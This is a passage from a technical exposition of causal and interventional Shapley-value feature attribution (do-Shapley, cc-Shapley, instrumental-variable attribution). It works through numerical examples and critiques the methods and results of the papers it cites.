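This causal order allows 48 of the 5,040 possible feature orderings for asymmetric values, which therefore use only 20 of the 128 coalitions, while symmetric causal values still use all 128. For example, when only the cosine is fixed, shapr draws the trend from its ordinary distribution, then the sine given the trend, and finally the four weather features given the trend, sine and cosine.

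Marginal Shapley values explained the forecasts mostly by temperature. Causal values gave the season much more credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter. To make the difference concrete, Heskes and colleagues picked two days in 2012 with similar temperatures and predictions:

| Day | Temperature | Predicted rentals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | 13 °C | 6,117 |
| 3 December | 13.27 °C | 6,241 |

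These are real counterparts of the autumn and winter days in the norm-theory example. The temperature and the forecast were both low for an October day and high for a December day. Marginal values again gave nearly the same explanation for both. Asymmetric values put most emphasis on the cosine. Symmetric causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, and Heskes and colleagues preferred them as the more natural explanation. Their preference is a judgement about what people find natural, since they had no correct attribution to compare with and did not ask any users.

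The two asymmetric versions, conditional and causal, were almost indistinguishable, which the third special case may explain. The versions can differ only when one of the two season variables is known and the other is missing. These variables, a cosine and a sine, are nearly uncorrelated over whole years. In a normal distribution, this makes them nearly independent, so observing one gives almost no information about the other. For the same reason, the discrepancy between the theorem and the pseudocode should hardly matter in this study.

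But the normal distribution also misses a strong dependence. The trend is the number of days since January 2011, so it determines the date and therefore both season variables exactly. These variables rise and fall in waves as the trend increases, and over two full years the linear correlation between trend and cosine is almost zero. A fitted normal distribution therefore treats the trend as uninformative about the cosine. Under the exact distribution, asymmetric values, which always add the trend first, would give both season variables zero credit instead of most of it, because the trend would already reveal the season.

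In the study's result, the choice of distribution separates the growth of the rental scheme from the season. The causal graph does not express that the trend is meant to represent growth and not the calendar date, though this is a reasonable aim and could be offered as a defence of the result. In Olsen's replication of the asymmetric conditional values, two more flexible estimators gave similar results to each other. Compared with them, the normal distribution shrank the attributions to the trend and made more of the cosine's attributions negative.

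Heskes and colleagues declared the members of the weather group interacting because they did not know how to represent the relations between them. But this is a definite claim about interventions. It implies that setting the feeling temperature changes the distribution of the actual temperature as much as observing it would, although how warm a day feels depends on the actual temperature and not the other way round. It would be better to put the feeling temperature in a later group of its own. Declaring the group confounded would also be wrong, because that would mean the actual temperature has no effect on how warm the day feels.

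These choices matter more when the features depend strongly on each other. In a second study, Heskes and colleagues explained a neural network that separates healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. They placed age, gender, education and a genetic risk factor, APOE4, first in the causal order, then the protein amyloid beta, and then two further biological markers. They assumed confounding within the first and last groups. The dependencies were fairly weak, and the marginal values were similar to the symmetric causal values. Asymmetric causal values gave more weight to APOE4, which received all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta. *CAGE* (2024) extended the chain-graph approach from single predictions to a model's overall behaviour, and also used a graph with three ordered groups for Alzheimer's data.

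## Full causal graphs with latent confounders

Ordered groups cannot describe every relation between two features. Suppose that obesity (X1) worsens sleep apnoea (X2) and that a genetic predisposition causes both. Putting the two features in separate groups rules out the shared cause, and putting them in one confounded group rules out the effect of obesity on sleep apnoea. Heskes and colleagues accept this limit so that users need only partial causal knowledge. A user who knows more can draw the full graph, including latent confounders.

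Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define attributions for such graphs and call them do-Shapley values. Their value function is

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

If Y is a model's prediction f(X), this is the causal value function, so do-Shapley values equal causal Shapley values. Y can also be a real outcome, which may share hidden causes with the features. In the examples below, Y is a prediction unless stated otherwise.

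### Four requirements for causal credit

Jung and colleagues justify do-Shapley values by four requirements, which they state for an outcome with an average of 0:

- Perfect assignment: the credits add up to E[Y | do(x)], the expected outcome when someone sets every feature.
- Causal irrelevance: a feature receives 0 if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other features someone has already set.
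- Causal symmetry: two features receive equal credit if setting either one always has the same effect on Y, whichever of the remaining features someone has already set.
- Causal approximation: for every coalition S, the credits of its members add up to roughly E[Y | do(x_S)]. More exactly, the credits minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions, for some positive weights.

They prove that do-Shapley values are the only attribution that meets all four. They argue that their theorem goes further than Shapley's because it compares all possible value functions.

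This overstates the result, since the fourth requirement, that the credits match E[Y | do(x_S)], already contains the value function. If the requirements referred to observed values instead of values set by intervention, much the same argument would lead to conditional Shapley values. The theorem is useful to someone who has already decided that credit should follow the effects of interventions, but it gives no independent reason for that decision.

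### An effect that the data do not determine

The graph for obesity and sleep apnoea has both X1 → X2 and X1 ↔ X2. To see what this does to the two-feature example, let Z be the hidden predisposition, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X1 = √0.8·Z + U1

X2 = a·X1 + ((0.8 − a)/√0.8)·Z + U2

where U1 and U2 are independent noise. The number a is the causal effect: if someone raises X1 by one unit, X2 rises by a on average. The rest of the association comes from Z.

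If U1 and U2 have variances that give both features variance 1, the covariance between the features is a + (0.8 − a) = 0.8 for every a. When the variables are normally distributed, their means, variances and covariance determine the joint distribution, so different values of a produce data with the same distribution.

They produce different attributions. Setting X1 to 1 cuts the arrow from Z to X1. Z still averages 0, so X2 averages a, and v({1}) = 10·a for the model f = 10·x2. The other coalition values stay the same, so X1 receives 5·a and X2 receives 20 − 5·a.

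| Causal part a | Confounded part 0.8 − a | v({1}) | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The top and bottom rows reproduce the earlier results for the latent confounder and the chain, but a can also fall outside the range from 0 to 0.8. If the hidden cause raises one feature and lowers the other, a can be 1, and X1 receives 5. If obesity slightly reduced sleep apnoea and the predisposition masked this effect, a could be −0.2, and X1 would receive −1.

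More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the 0.8 slope more precise but would not separate the slope into its two parts. An experiment that sets X1 would reveal a. Conditional Shapley values still give X1 a credit of 4, and asymmetric conditional values give it 8, because neither method uses a. For the same reason, neither number is an estimate of 5·a.

The Shapley formula uses every coalition, so Jung and colleagues call do-Shapley values identifiable only if v(S) is identifiable for every S. This condition can be stricter than necessary when we know the model's formula. Suppose we add a term 3·x3 to the model, and X3 has no connection with the other two features. X3 then receives 3·(x3 − E[X3]) for any a. X1 and X2 still receive a total of 20, and only the split between them remains unknown.

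### Graphs that allow an answer

Checking all 2^n coalitions soon becomes impractical as n grows. Jung and colleagues show that identifiability is guaranteed if no variable is connected to its own child by a path consisting only of two-headed arrows. Checking this condition takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables.

The condition is easier to apply with confounded components. Two variables belong to the same component if a path of two-headed arrows connects them, and a variable without two-headed arrows forms its own component. The condition requires every variable to be in a different component from each of its children. It fails for X1 → X2 with X1 ↔ X2, and also for X1 → X2 with X1 ↔ X3 ↔ X2, even though no hidden cause directly affects both X1 and X2 in the second graph.

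One of their identifiable graphs has arrows from X1 and X3 to X2, a latent confounder X1 ↔ X3, and arrows from all three features to Y. The components are {X1, X3} and {X2}. The features' joint distribution has one factor for each:

p(x1, x2, x3) = p(x1, x3) · p(x2 | x1, x3)

Setting X1 changes the two factors in different ways. In the first, the usual mechanism no longer determines X1, so we sum over its values and p(x1, x3) becomes p(x3). In the second, X1 is a cause of X2 and keeps the value that someone gave it. Therefore

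p(x2, x3 | do(x1)) = p(x3) · p(x2 | x1, x3).

In the unidentifiable graph, X1 and X2 share the single factor p(x1, x2). We would have to sum over X1 and also hold it fixed as a cause of X2 within that factor, and we cannot separate these two roles using the data.

Measuring another variable can solve the problem. Suppose obesity affects sleep apnoea only through fat around the airway, M, and the predisposition affects M only through obesity. The graph becomes X1 → M → X2 with X1 ↔ X2. X1's only child is now M, which is in a different component from X1, so the condition holds. If M rises by 0.6 for each unit of X1, and X2 rises by 0.5 for each unit of M among people with the same X1, then a = 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3. X1 gets 1.5 when the credit is divided between X1 and X2 alone.

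So M can help determine the credit without receiving any. Jung and colleagues let users restrict credit to some variables by removing the others from the graph and adding arrows that preserve their effects. But removing M brings back X1 → X2 alongside X1 ↔ X2, so we need to check identifiability on the full graph first.

Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove that all coalition values are identifiable if and only if the values for single features are. This gives an exact test that, with 20 features, takes 20 checks instead of more than a million. In the two-feature example, the check on X1 fails.

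### A confounded graph in numbers

Jung and colleagues' simulations include the identifiable graph above, with binary features. A hidden variable U is 1 with probability 0.4. X1 is 1 with probability 0.8 when U = 0 and 0.2 when U = 1. X3 is 1 with probability 0.4 when U = 0 and is always 1 when U = 1. X2 is always 1 when X1 and X3 are both 1, and otherwise is 1 with probability 0.3. The mean outcome is 3·x1 + 0.4·x2 + x3, which we can treat as the model.

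For a case where all three features are 1, the prediction is 4.4. These equations give the following coalition values:

| Features in S | Distribution of the others after setting S | v(S) when setting | v(S) when observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As in the data | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| X1 | p(x3) · p(x2 given x1, x3) | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| X2 | p(x1, x3) | 2.72 | 3.37 |
| X3 | p(x1) · p(x2 given x1, x3) | 2.96 | 2.51 |
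| X1, X2 | p(x3) | 4.04 | 4.16 |
| X1, X3 | p(x2 given x1, x3) | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| X2, X3 | p(x1) | 3.08 | 3.53 |
| All | None missing | 4.40 | 4.40 |

Observing X3 = 1 hardly changes the expected prediction, even though X3 adds a full point to it. The observation makes U = 1 more likely, which makes X1 = 1 less likely and cancels the gain. Setting X3 to 1 gives no information about U, so the expected prediction rises to 2.96. Observing X2 = 1 raises the expected prediction more than setting it does, because the observation suggests that X1 and X3 are also 1, while setting X2 changes neither of them.

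| Feature | do-Shapley | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.37 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| X2 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| X3 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Conditional values rank X2 above X3, although X2 has the smallest coefficient and affects no other feature. Marginal values are closer to the do-Shapley values here because the only effects between features are on X2, which has little weight in the model.

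### Estimating the effects from data

Jung and colleagues develop three estimators of v(S) for graphs without latent confounders and for graphs in which no feature affects another.

- Inverse probability weighting takes the cases that already have the required values for the features in S. It divides each outcome by the probability of having those values, given the variables that the method adjusts for, and then averages. Rare combinations therefore receive large weights.
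- Outcome regression predicts Y from the features, replaces the features in S with the required values, and averages over the others. When features affect one another, it does this in stages, working back through the causal order.
- Double machine learning starts with the regression estimate and uses the weights to correct for the regression's errors.

The advantage of the last estimator is that its bias depends on the product of the errors in the regressions and the probabilities. If either the regressions or the probabilities are correct, the bias disappears as the sample grows. If both are off by 0.1, the product is only about 0.01. All three estimators fit their models on one half of the data, evaluate them on the other half, and then swap the halves, so that no flexible model is evaluated on the data it was trained on. They also sample random feature orders instead of evaluating every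 coalition.

The simulations used three graphs: the confounded one above, the same graph without its hidden cause, and one with a hidden cause but no arrows between features. Sample sizes ranged from 100 to 1,000. With well-fitted models, the three estimators performed about equally well. When Jung and colleagues added errors that shrank slowly with sample size, double machine learning converged fastest and varied least. It also converged when they misspecified either the regression or the probabilities.

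They then compared feature rankings with those from the true do-Shapley values, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

| Graph | Double machine learning | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder and arrows between features | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| Arrows between features only | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| Confounder only | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Conditional values did worst on the graph without hidden confounding, so confounding cannot be the only reason for the gap. In that graph, X2 is still an effect of X1 and X3, so observing X2 gives information about both. As in the tests by Aas and colleagues and by Janzing and colleagues, the reference values follow one of the competing definitions, so the results cannot show which definition a user should want.

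### One trained model for every coalition

For other graphs with latent confounders, Jung and colleagues knew of no general estimator. Each coalition can have its own formula, and each formula may contain several distributions to estimate. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues replace these formulas with a single structural causal model, which they train once and then use for every coalition. An estimand is a formula that expresses a causal effect in terms of observed distributions, hence the name of their approach. It works as follows:

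1. Check that the effects are identifiable on the assumed graph.
2. Give each feature a trainable function of its parents, its latent confounders and its own noise. The distributions of the noise and the confounders can be arbitrary, for example standard normal.
3. Train the functions until the model reproduces the observed joint distribution. The hidden variables have no recorded values, so training averages over random draws of them.
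4. For each coalition, draw the hidden variables and compute the features in causal order, but keep those in S at their fixed values.
5. Run the prediction model on the results and average its output.

If an effect is identifiable, the graph and the observed distribution determine it, so the trained model gives the same effect as the true model even if its invented hidden variables look nothing like the real ones.

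The first step matters for the same reason. On the graph X1 → X2 with X1 ↔ X2, a network could fit the data perfectly with a = 0, 0.3 or 0.8. Training would settle on one such value, and a good fit would not show that the choice was arbitrary.

### The salary and synthetic tests

Parafita and colleagues illustrate the values with a salary graph that has no latent confounders. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. All four variables take the values 0 and 1:

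- Age is 1 with probability 0.25.
- Education is 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.5·age.
- Seniority is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.25·age + 0.5·education.
- Salary is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.5·education + 0.3·seniority.

Let 1 stand for older, educated, senior and well paid. A young, educated, senior employee has a 90% chance of a high salary, compared with an average of 39.25%. Working through the coalitions divides the difference, in percentage points, like this:

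| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | −4.9 | −4.7 |
| Education | 31.3 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| Seniority | 19.5 | 25.9 | 16.1 |

Education's attribution increases most under the causal calculation because education also makes seniority more likely. Seniority gets extra credit in the conditional values because it is evidence of education, even though promoting someone does not give them a degree. Parafita and colleagues found that conditional values were generally closer to do-Shapley values than marginal values were. For this employee, however, the marginal values for education and seniority are closer.

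A harder test had five features in a chain, X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 → X5, with a latent confounder X2 ↔ X4. The model used only X1, X2 and X5. X2, X3 and X4 follow the same pattern as obesity, airway fat and sleep apnoea. Jung and colleagues' condition covers this graph, since X2 and X4 are in the same component but neither is a child of the other. Parafita and colleagues thought that no graphical rule covered it, so they planned to check all 32 coalitions for identifiability.

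They generated 30 datasets and calculated the true do-Shapley values by intervening on the equations that produced the data. They then compared several kinds of trainable model. A linear model fitted the nonlinear data poorly and had the largest errors. A Deep Causal Graph, which uses neural networks and can represent complicated distributions, was the most accurate when the confounder was hidden. Models that fit the data better also gave more accurate attributions, as the theory predicts for identifiable effects. Compared with the do-Shapley values, marginal Shapley values gave too much importance to X1 and X5 and too little to X3 and X4, which the model does not use.

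The test did not include Jung and colleagues' estimators, because each coalition would have needed its own formula, so it does not show how much more or less accurate the single model is than those estimators. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their approach lacks a guarantee like that of double machine learning, which can tolerate a wrong regression or wrong probabilities. An error in one learned function can also spread to the features that depend on it.

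### Skipping redundant coalitions

Even if we train only one model, we still have up to 2^n coalition values to compute, but many of them are equal. In the two-feature example, v({2}) and v({1,2}) are both 20, because X1 can affect the prediction only through X2, which is already fixed.

Parafita and colleagues call a coalition a frontier for a feature if it blocks every directed path from that feature to the output, so adding the feature to the coalition changes nothing. Latent confounders do not affect this rule, because setting a feature also removes its connection to its hidden causes.

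Their Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm goes through a coalition's features in reverse causal order. From each feature that the model does not use directly, it follows the arrows forwards, stopping at any other fixed feature. If no path reaches the output, it drops the feature. It then stores the value of the reduced coalition and reuses it whenever another coalition reduces to the same set. In the five-feature test graph, X4 makes X3 redundant, and X5 makes both redundant, so the algorithm calculates values for only 16 of the 32 coalitions.

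On random graphs with up to 20 features, the share of coalitions left to evaluate approached the probability of an arrow between two variables. With a probability of 0.1, the algorithm eventually eliminated the need to evaluate about 90% of coalitions. In timing tests with a probability of 0.25, it was about ten times as fast as evaluating every sampled coalition and twice as fast as only storing repeated results.

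The gain was much smaller with 100 features, because with so many features random orders rarely lead to the same coalition twice, even after reduction. Explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took 26 minutes and 1 second without stored values, 25 minutes and 20 seconds with ordinary storage, and 21 minutes and 14 seconds with the algorithm, about 18% less than without stored values. The reductions took only 8 seconds. Training took 16 seconds, and the average estimation error was 0.000271.

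There is no saving if the model uses every feature directly, as many prediction models do. Parafita and colleagues recommend leaving out inputs that add nothing once the direct causes of the outcome are known, but this does not help someone explaining an existing model.

Witter and colleagues use the same redundancies to calculate exact Shapley values. They group coalitions with equal v(S) and calculate each group's total weight in the Shapley formula. In the two-feature example, the group containing {2} and {1,2} has weight zero for X1, which leaves (v({1}) − v(∅))/2 = c/2. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of groups, which ranges from about n to 2^n depending on the graph. If there are too many groups to evaluate, they sample coalitions from different groups instead of sampling the same group repeatedly.

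### What the graph decides in advance

Parafita and colleagues also applied their method to two real datasets, where they explained the outcome itself instead of a prediction. For one, a set of health-survey data from 2015, they chose 10 of the 21 features, drew a causal graph based on common sense, and calculated attributions for 1,000 people. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index (BMI) mattered most for diabetes. A BMI above 30 raised a person's probability of diabetes by up to 20 percentage points, and a lower BMI reduced it by up to 10.

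Smoking received no credit because the graph contained no directed path from smoking to diabetes, and it would have received none whatever the survey data showed. Parafita and colleagues warn readers not to treat the findings as medical conclusions.

The other dataset was an hourly version of the Washington bicycle data. Hour of the day was the most influential feature, with positive attributions from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Temperature came next and mostly lowered rentals, especially below 15 °C and above 35 °C. Humidity mattered only above 80%, and wind only above 15 km/h. These patterns are plausible, but they cannot confirm the graph because there was no experiment to compare them with.

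A small change to a graph can also make an answer impossible. In the salary example, suppose that unmeasured ambition affects both education and seniority. Education already affects seniority, so the graph now contains the same pattern as the unidentifiable two-feature case. The observed data can stay the same, but they no longer determine how much of the association between education and seniority is causal. Anyone who leaves ambition out of the graph will still get attributions that look precise.

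Even with the right graph, the theory assumes that every combination of feature values has a nonzero probability, so it does not apply to cases like the driving example, where licensed children have zero probability.

If an effect is not identifiable, Parafita and colleagues' procedure stops with an error. That is better than returning an arbitrary number, but a range could sometimes be more useful. For example, if we assume that obesity does not reduce sleep apnoea and that the hidden predisposition does not affect the two in opposite directions, a lies between 0 and 0.8. X1's attribution is then between 0 and 4, and X2's is between 16 and 20. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still listed the interaction between attribution and unobserved confounding as an open question in July 2026.

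## Attributing the real outcome instead of the prediction

A hidden cause can affect a model's forecast of bicycle rentals only through the inputs, but it can affect the actual number of rentals directly. If it also affects a feature, an attribution that is correct for the forecast can be badly wrong for the actual rentals.

### A coefficient that absorbs a hidden cause

Let U and N be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

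X = U + N

Y = 2·X + 3·U

We observe X and Y but not U. If someone raises X by 1, Y rises by 2, but a regression of Y on X gives a slope of 3.5. The covariance of X and Y is 2·Var(X) + 3·Cov(X, U) = 4 + 3 = 7, and X has variance 2, so the slope is 7/2. The extra 1.5 comes from U, which has a coefficient of 3 and is half a unit higher on average for each additional unit of X.

The trained model is therefore f = 3.5·x. For a case with x = 2, it predicts 7, compared with an average of 0, so X receives an attribution of 7. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all agree here because there is only one feature. The attribution is correct for the model, because entering 2 instead of 0 raises the output by 7. But setting the real X to 2 raises the outcome by only 4 on average. No value function that averages f can remove this difference, because the coefficient 3.5 is part of f.

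The model's mean squared error is 4.5, while a model with the causal coefficient, 2·x, has an error of 9. The first model predicts better because cases with a high X tend to have a high U, and its coefficient on X reflects that association.

The do-Shapley value of X for the outcome is 4, but data on X and Y alone cannot identify it because X both affects Y and shares a hidden cause with it. It is also less clear what the credits for an outcome should add up to. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* proves that they add up to y − E[Y] if Y's own noise is also credited with y minus the average outcome given Y's observed causes. The proof assumes that the noise is additive and that no latent confounder is connected to Y. The example violates the second assumption. In a case with x = 2 and U = 0.5, y is 5.5, so X would receive 4 and the noise 5.5 − 7 = −1.5.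 These add up to 2.5 instead of y − E[Y] = 5.5.

### Discounts and bug reports

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation, show what this can mean for a business. They simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained XGBoost on eight features to predict who would renew. The model had no data on how much each customer needed the product. Customers with a greater need renew more often and report more bugs, and they tend to get smaller discounts. SHAP ranked three features as the most important:

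| Feature | Effect of a higher value on the prediction | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers it | Small increase |
| Ad spending | Raises it | None |
| Bugs reported | Raises it | None |

The attributions correctly describe the model, which is suitable for forecasting revenue. But a manager who used them to decide how to keep customers would cut discounts and might even conclude that bugs help.

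This kind of mistake can happen without a hidden cause, as it does with ad spending. Monthly usage and recent upgrades, which are both in the data, determine ad spending and also make renewal more likely. XGBoost tends to produce simple models, so its predictions rely on ad spending as a summary of the two. Dillon and colleagues corrected for this by predicting ad spending and renewal from the possible confounders, then testing whether the leftover variation in one was related to the leftover variation in the other. They found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal (p = 0.85). The same adjustment cannot fix the result for discounts, because nobody recorded customers' need for the product.

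### Removing the confounder with an instrument

Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, change the model instead of the value function. They use an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics for estimating effects despite hidden confounding. It must meet three conditions:

- Relevance: it is correlated with the confounded feature.
- Exogeneity: it is uncorrelated with the hidden confounder.
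- Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through the confounded feature.

In the example above, N would be a perfect instrument if we could record it. Raising N by 1 raises X by 1 and Y by 2, so the effect of X on Y is 2/1 = 2. We can easily check relevance in data, but we usually have to argue for the other two conditions from what we know about how the world works, because the confounder is unobserved.

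The main example that Sun and colleagues use is income. Ability affects both education and income, so a model without data on ability gives education some of ability's credit. In their toy version, ability is uniform between 0 and 1, education is ability plus another such variable, working time is also uniform between 0 and 1, and

income = education · working time + ability.

Take a person with education 1.5 and working time 1. If we attribute only the product, education receives 0.375 and working time 0.625. A model trained to predict income from the two features also learns that people with education 1.5 have an average ability of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for everyone. Education then receives 0.25 more, or 0.625, while working time still receives 0.625. (The paper prints 0.875 and 0.625 for education with and without the bias, because its table lists one average as 0.5 that should be 1.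 The excess of 0.25 is correct.)

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the error when the value function uses interventions. Taken literally, the formula gives zero, because setting someone's education does not change their ability. But the error remains, because the model has learned a term for expected ability at each level of education, and this term changes whenever the education input does.

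To remove that term, they write the outcome as y = g(features) + ε, where ε is the direct effect of the confounder, and aim for a model f = g + E[ε]. The constant E[ε] cancels from every contribution, so attributing f is the same as attributing g. Training has two stages:

1. Train a model of how the confounded feature is distributed, given the instrument and the other features.
2. Train f so that its average output over values drawn from that distribution matches the outcome.

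In the linear example, when N = n, X averages n and Y averages 2·n. A model f = b·x then outputs b·n on average, so the second stage gives b = 2. For the case x = 2, X receives an attribution of 4. We can calculate this with ordinary Shapley values or with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the case.

The second stage has to average the outputs of f before comparing them with the outcome. XGBoost cannot be trained this way, so for such models Sun and colleagues create a synthetic dataset with several drawn values of the feature for each original row, and then train as usual. This should introduce a new bias. In the linear example, each drawn value is n plus a fresh random part unrelated to Y, so the regression slope would be 1, which is closer than 3.5 to the true value of 2 but too low. In their tests with XGBoost,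 the method usually beat ordinary SHAP but did worse when the confounder was weak. Sun and colleagues attribute this to errors from the first stage, but the bias from the random draws may also contribute.

### Tests on synthetic and wage data

Sun and colleagues generated two synthetic datasets, each with one confounded feature, six other features and an instrument. They varied the strength of the confounder and lowered the features by between 0.125 and 0.5 to create baseline inputs. The data came from known equations, so they could calculate the correct attributions. In one dataset, the confounded feature adds its own value to the outcome, so lowering it by 0.25 should give an attribution of 0.25. With neural networks, the instrument-based versions of SHAP and integrated gradients had clearly smaller errors than the ordinary versions.

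Their main real dataset covers 758 people in the US labour market. The outcome is the logarithm of weekly earnings, the confounded feature is years of education, and the instrument is the mother's years of education. The data include IQ scores and a test of knowledge about the world of work. Sun and colleagues left these scores out to hide ability, then used the attributions from a model that included them as the benchmark. The table shows the relative error in the average attribution to education when the baseline has fewer years of schooling:

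| Years removed | SHAP | SHAP with instrument | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.184 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.569 | 0.172 | 0.583 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 0.146 | 0.538 | 0.135 |

The instrument removes at least two thirds of the error in each of these rows. But the test compares averages over all 758 people, so errors for individuals can cancel out, and the benchmark assumes that two test scores capture everything that confounds education and earnings.

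The instrument itself is also doubtful. The mother's education has a correlation of 0.34 with the person's own education, but also 0.23 with IQ and 0.20 with the job-knowledge score. If these scores measure ability, the instrument is correlated with the confounder it should be independent of. Sun and colleagues concede that it is not ideal. In the linear example, an instrument Ψ gives the coefficient

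2 + 3 · Cov(Ψ, U) / Cov(Ψ, X),

so a correlation with the confounder does most damage when the instrument has little connection with the feature.

This is a concern for their other real dataset, a US census sample in which the instrument is the quarter of the year a person was born in. Children born early in the year start school later, so those who leave at 16, the minimum age, have had less schooling. Birth quarter is a more plausible source of random variation than a mother's education, but it has only a small effect on schooling. Among people born in the 1920s, average schooling ranged from 11.39 years for the first quarter to 11.57 for the fourth. Using the instrument lowered the average attribution to one extra year of education, as a share of the log wage, from 0.0218 to 0.0206. A decrease is expected if ability inflates the apparent return to education, but the dataset has no ability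 scores to check the size of the correction.

Even with a perfect instrument, a bank or employer would not normally use the new model, because it predicts less accurately. Sun and colleagues state that they want to explain the outcome, not the output of a particular model. Their theory also assumes that the confounder's effect adds to that of the features, so it does not cover a confounder that changes how strongly education affects income.

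### When the outcome causes a feature

In diagnosis, the features are often effects of the outcome. Let X1 and Y be independent standard normal variables, and let X2 = Y + X1. The best predictor is f = x2 − x1, which always equals Y. X1 alone carries no information about Y, but subtracting it removes irrelevant variation from X2. Without X1, the best prediction is x2/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5.

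X1 is thus a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which would exclude X1. But according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), many popular attribution methods assign importance to suppressors, and whether Shapley values do so may depend on the value function.

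Take a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, so that both the prediction and the outcome are 2:

| Shapley values | Target | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Prediction | −1 | 3 |
| Causal | Prediction | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | Prediction or outcome | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | 0 | 0 |

Conditional values are the same for both targets because the best predictor and the outcome have the same average given any set of known features. They therefore cannot show whether a feature matters to the outcome or only helps the model use another feature. The do-Shapley values are zero because neither feature affects Y. These zeros are correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate a disease.

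### Observing one feature and setting the others

Martin and Haufe's *cc-Shapley* tries to keep the credit for X2 while removing the credit for X1. Its main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C and diabetes Y:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake C and diabetes Y are independent. But at a glucose level of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if carbohydrate intake was 20 and only 3% if it was 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore tend to be negative for a large breakfast, as if it protected against diabetes.

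This is collider bias. A collider on a path is a variable where two arrows meet, as in C → G ← Y. The path is normally blocked, but conditioning on the collider opens it and creates an association between its causes. Setting G to 125 would not create this association, because it would cut both arrows into G, so the value of G would give no information about breakfast or diabetes.

Martin and Haufe therefore observe the feature they are evaluating and set the others. The name cc-Shapley stands for "causal context Shapley". They keep the usual Shapley formula, but replace v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) with

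E[Y | x_i, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)].

In the example with X2 = Y + X1, X1 receives 0, because observing it gives no information about Y whether or not someone has set X2. Observing x2 = 3 alone raises the expected outcome from 0 to 1.5. If someone has set X1 to 1, observing x2 = 3 means that Y = 2. X2 receives the average of 1.5 and 2, which is 1.75.

X2 also receives 1.75 under conditional Shapley values, so it does not gain the 0.25 that X1 loses. The cc-Shapley values therefore add up to 1.75 and leave 0.25 of the outcome of 2 unassigned. The total falls short because a coalition's value can depend on which feature joined it last: E[Y | x1, do(x2)] is 0, but E[Y | x2, do(x1)] is 2. There is thus no single value function v(S), and Shapley's efficiency property no longer holds. Martin and Haufe accept this in order to remove collider bias.

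A feature provably receives an attribution of exactly zero if every path between it and the outcome is blocked in the causal graph. This is because interventions only remove arrows and the calculation does not condition on any of the other features, so a blocked path stays blocked.

The theorem does not mean that non-zero values measure causal effects, because the feature under evaluation still gets credit for any association with the outcome. This is why G can receive credit for diabetes. Martin and Haufe also assume no hidden confounders. In the earlier example with f = 3.5·x, there are no other features to set, so the cc-Shapley value of X would be E[Y | x = 2] − E[Y] = 7, with the same bias as before.

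### How cc-Shapley values behave in experiments

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to score each feature separately by E[Y | x_i] − E[Y]. Martin and Haufe reject this because it misses interactions. Their example, the product of two independent fair 0/1 variables, does not quite show this, since learning that one variable is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. The XOR function supports their point better because neither feature is informative alone.

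Their experiments nevertheless use these single-feature associations as the standard of comparison. In the first experiment, they generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and an outcome, and measured how the coefficient of X1 changed when they took X2 into account. Where X2 acted mainly as a collider, conditioning on it often moved the coefficient far from its single-feature value, while setting X2 by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged.

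The second experiment used simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raises their risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. BMI and diabetes both raise average blood sugar and current glucose, which are also features. Conditional Shapley values were negative for a high BMI, because at a given blood sugar level a high BMI makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The cc-Shapley values were positive. The blood measurements don't affect BMI or diabetes in this graph, so setting their values doesn't change either one, and the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its single-feature association.

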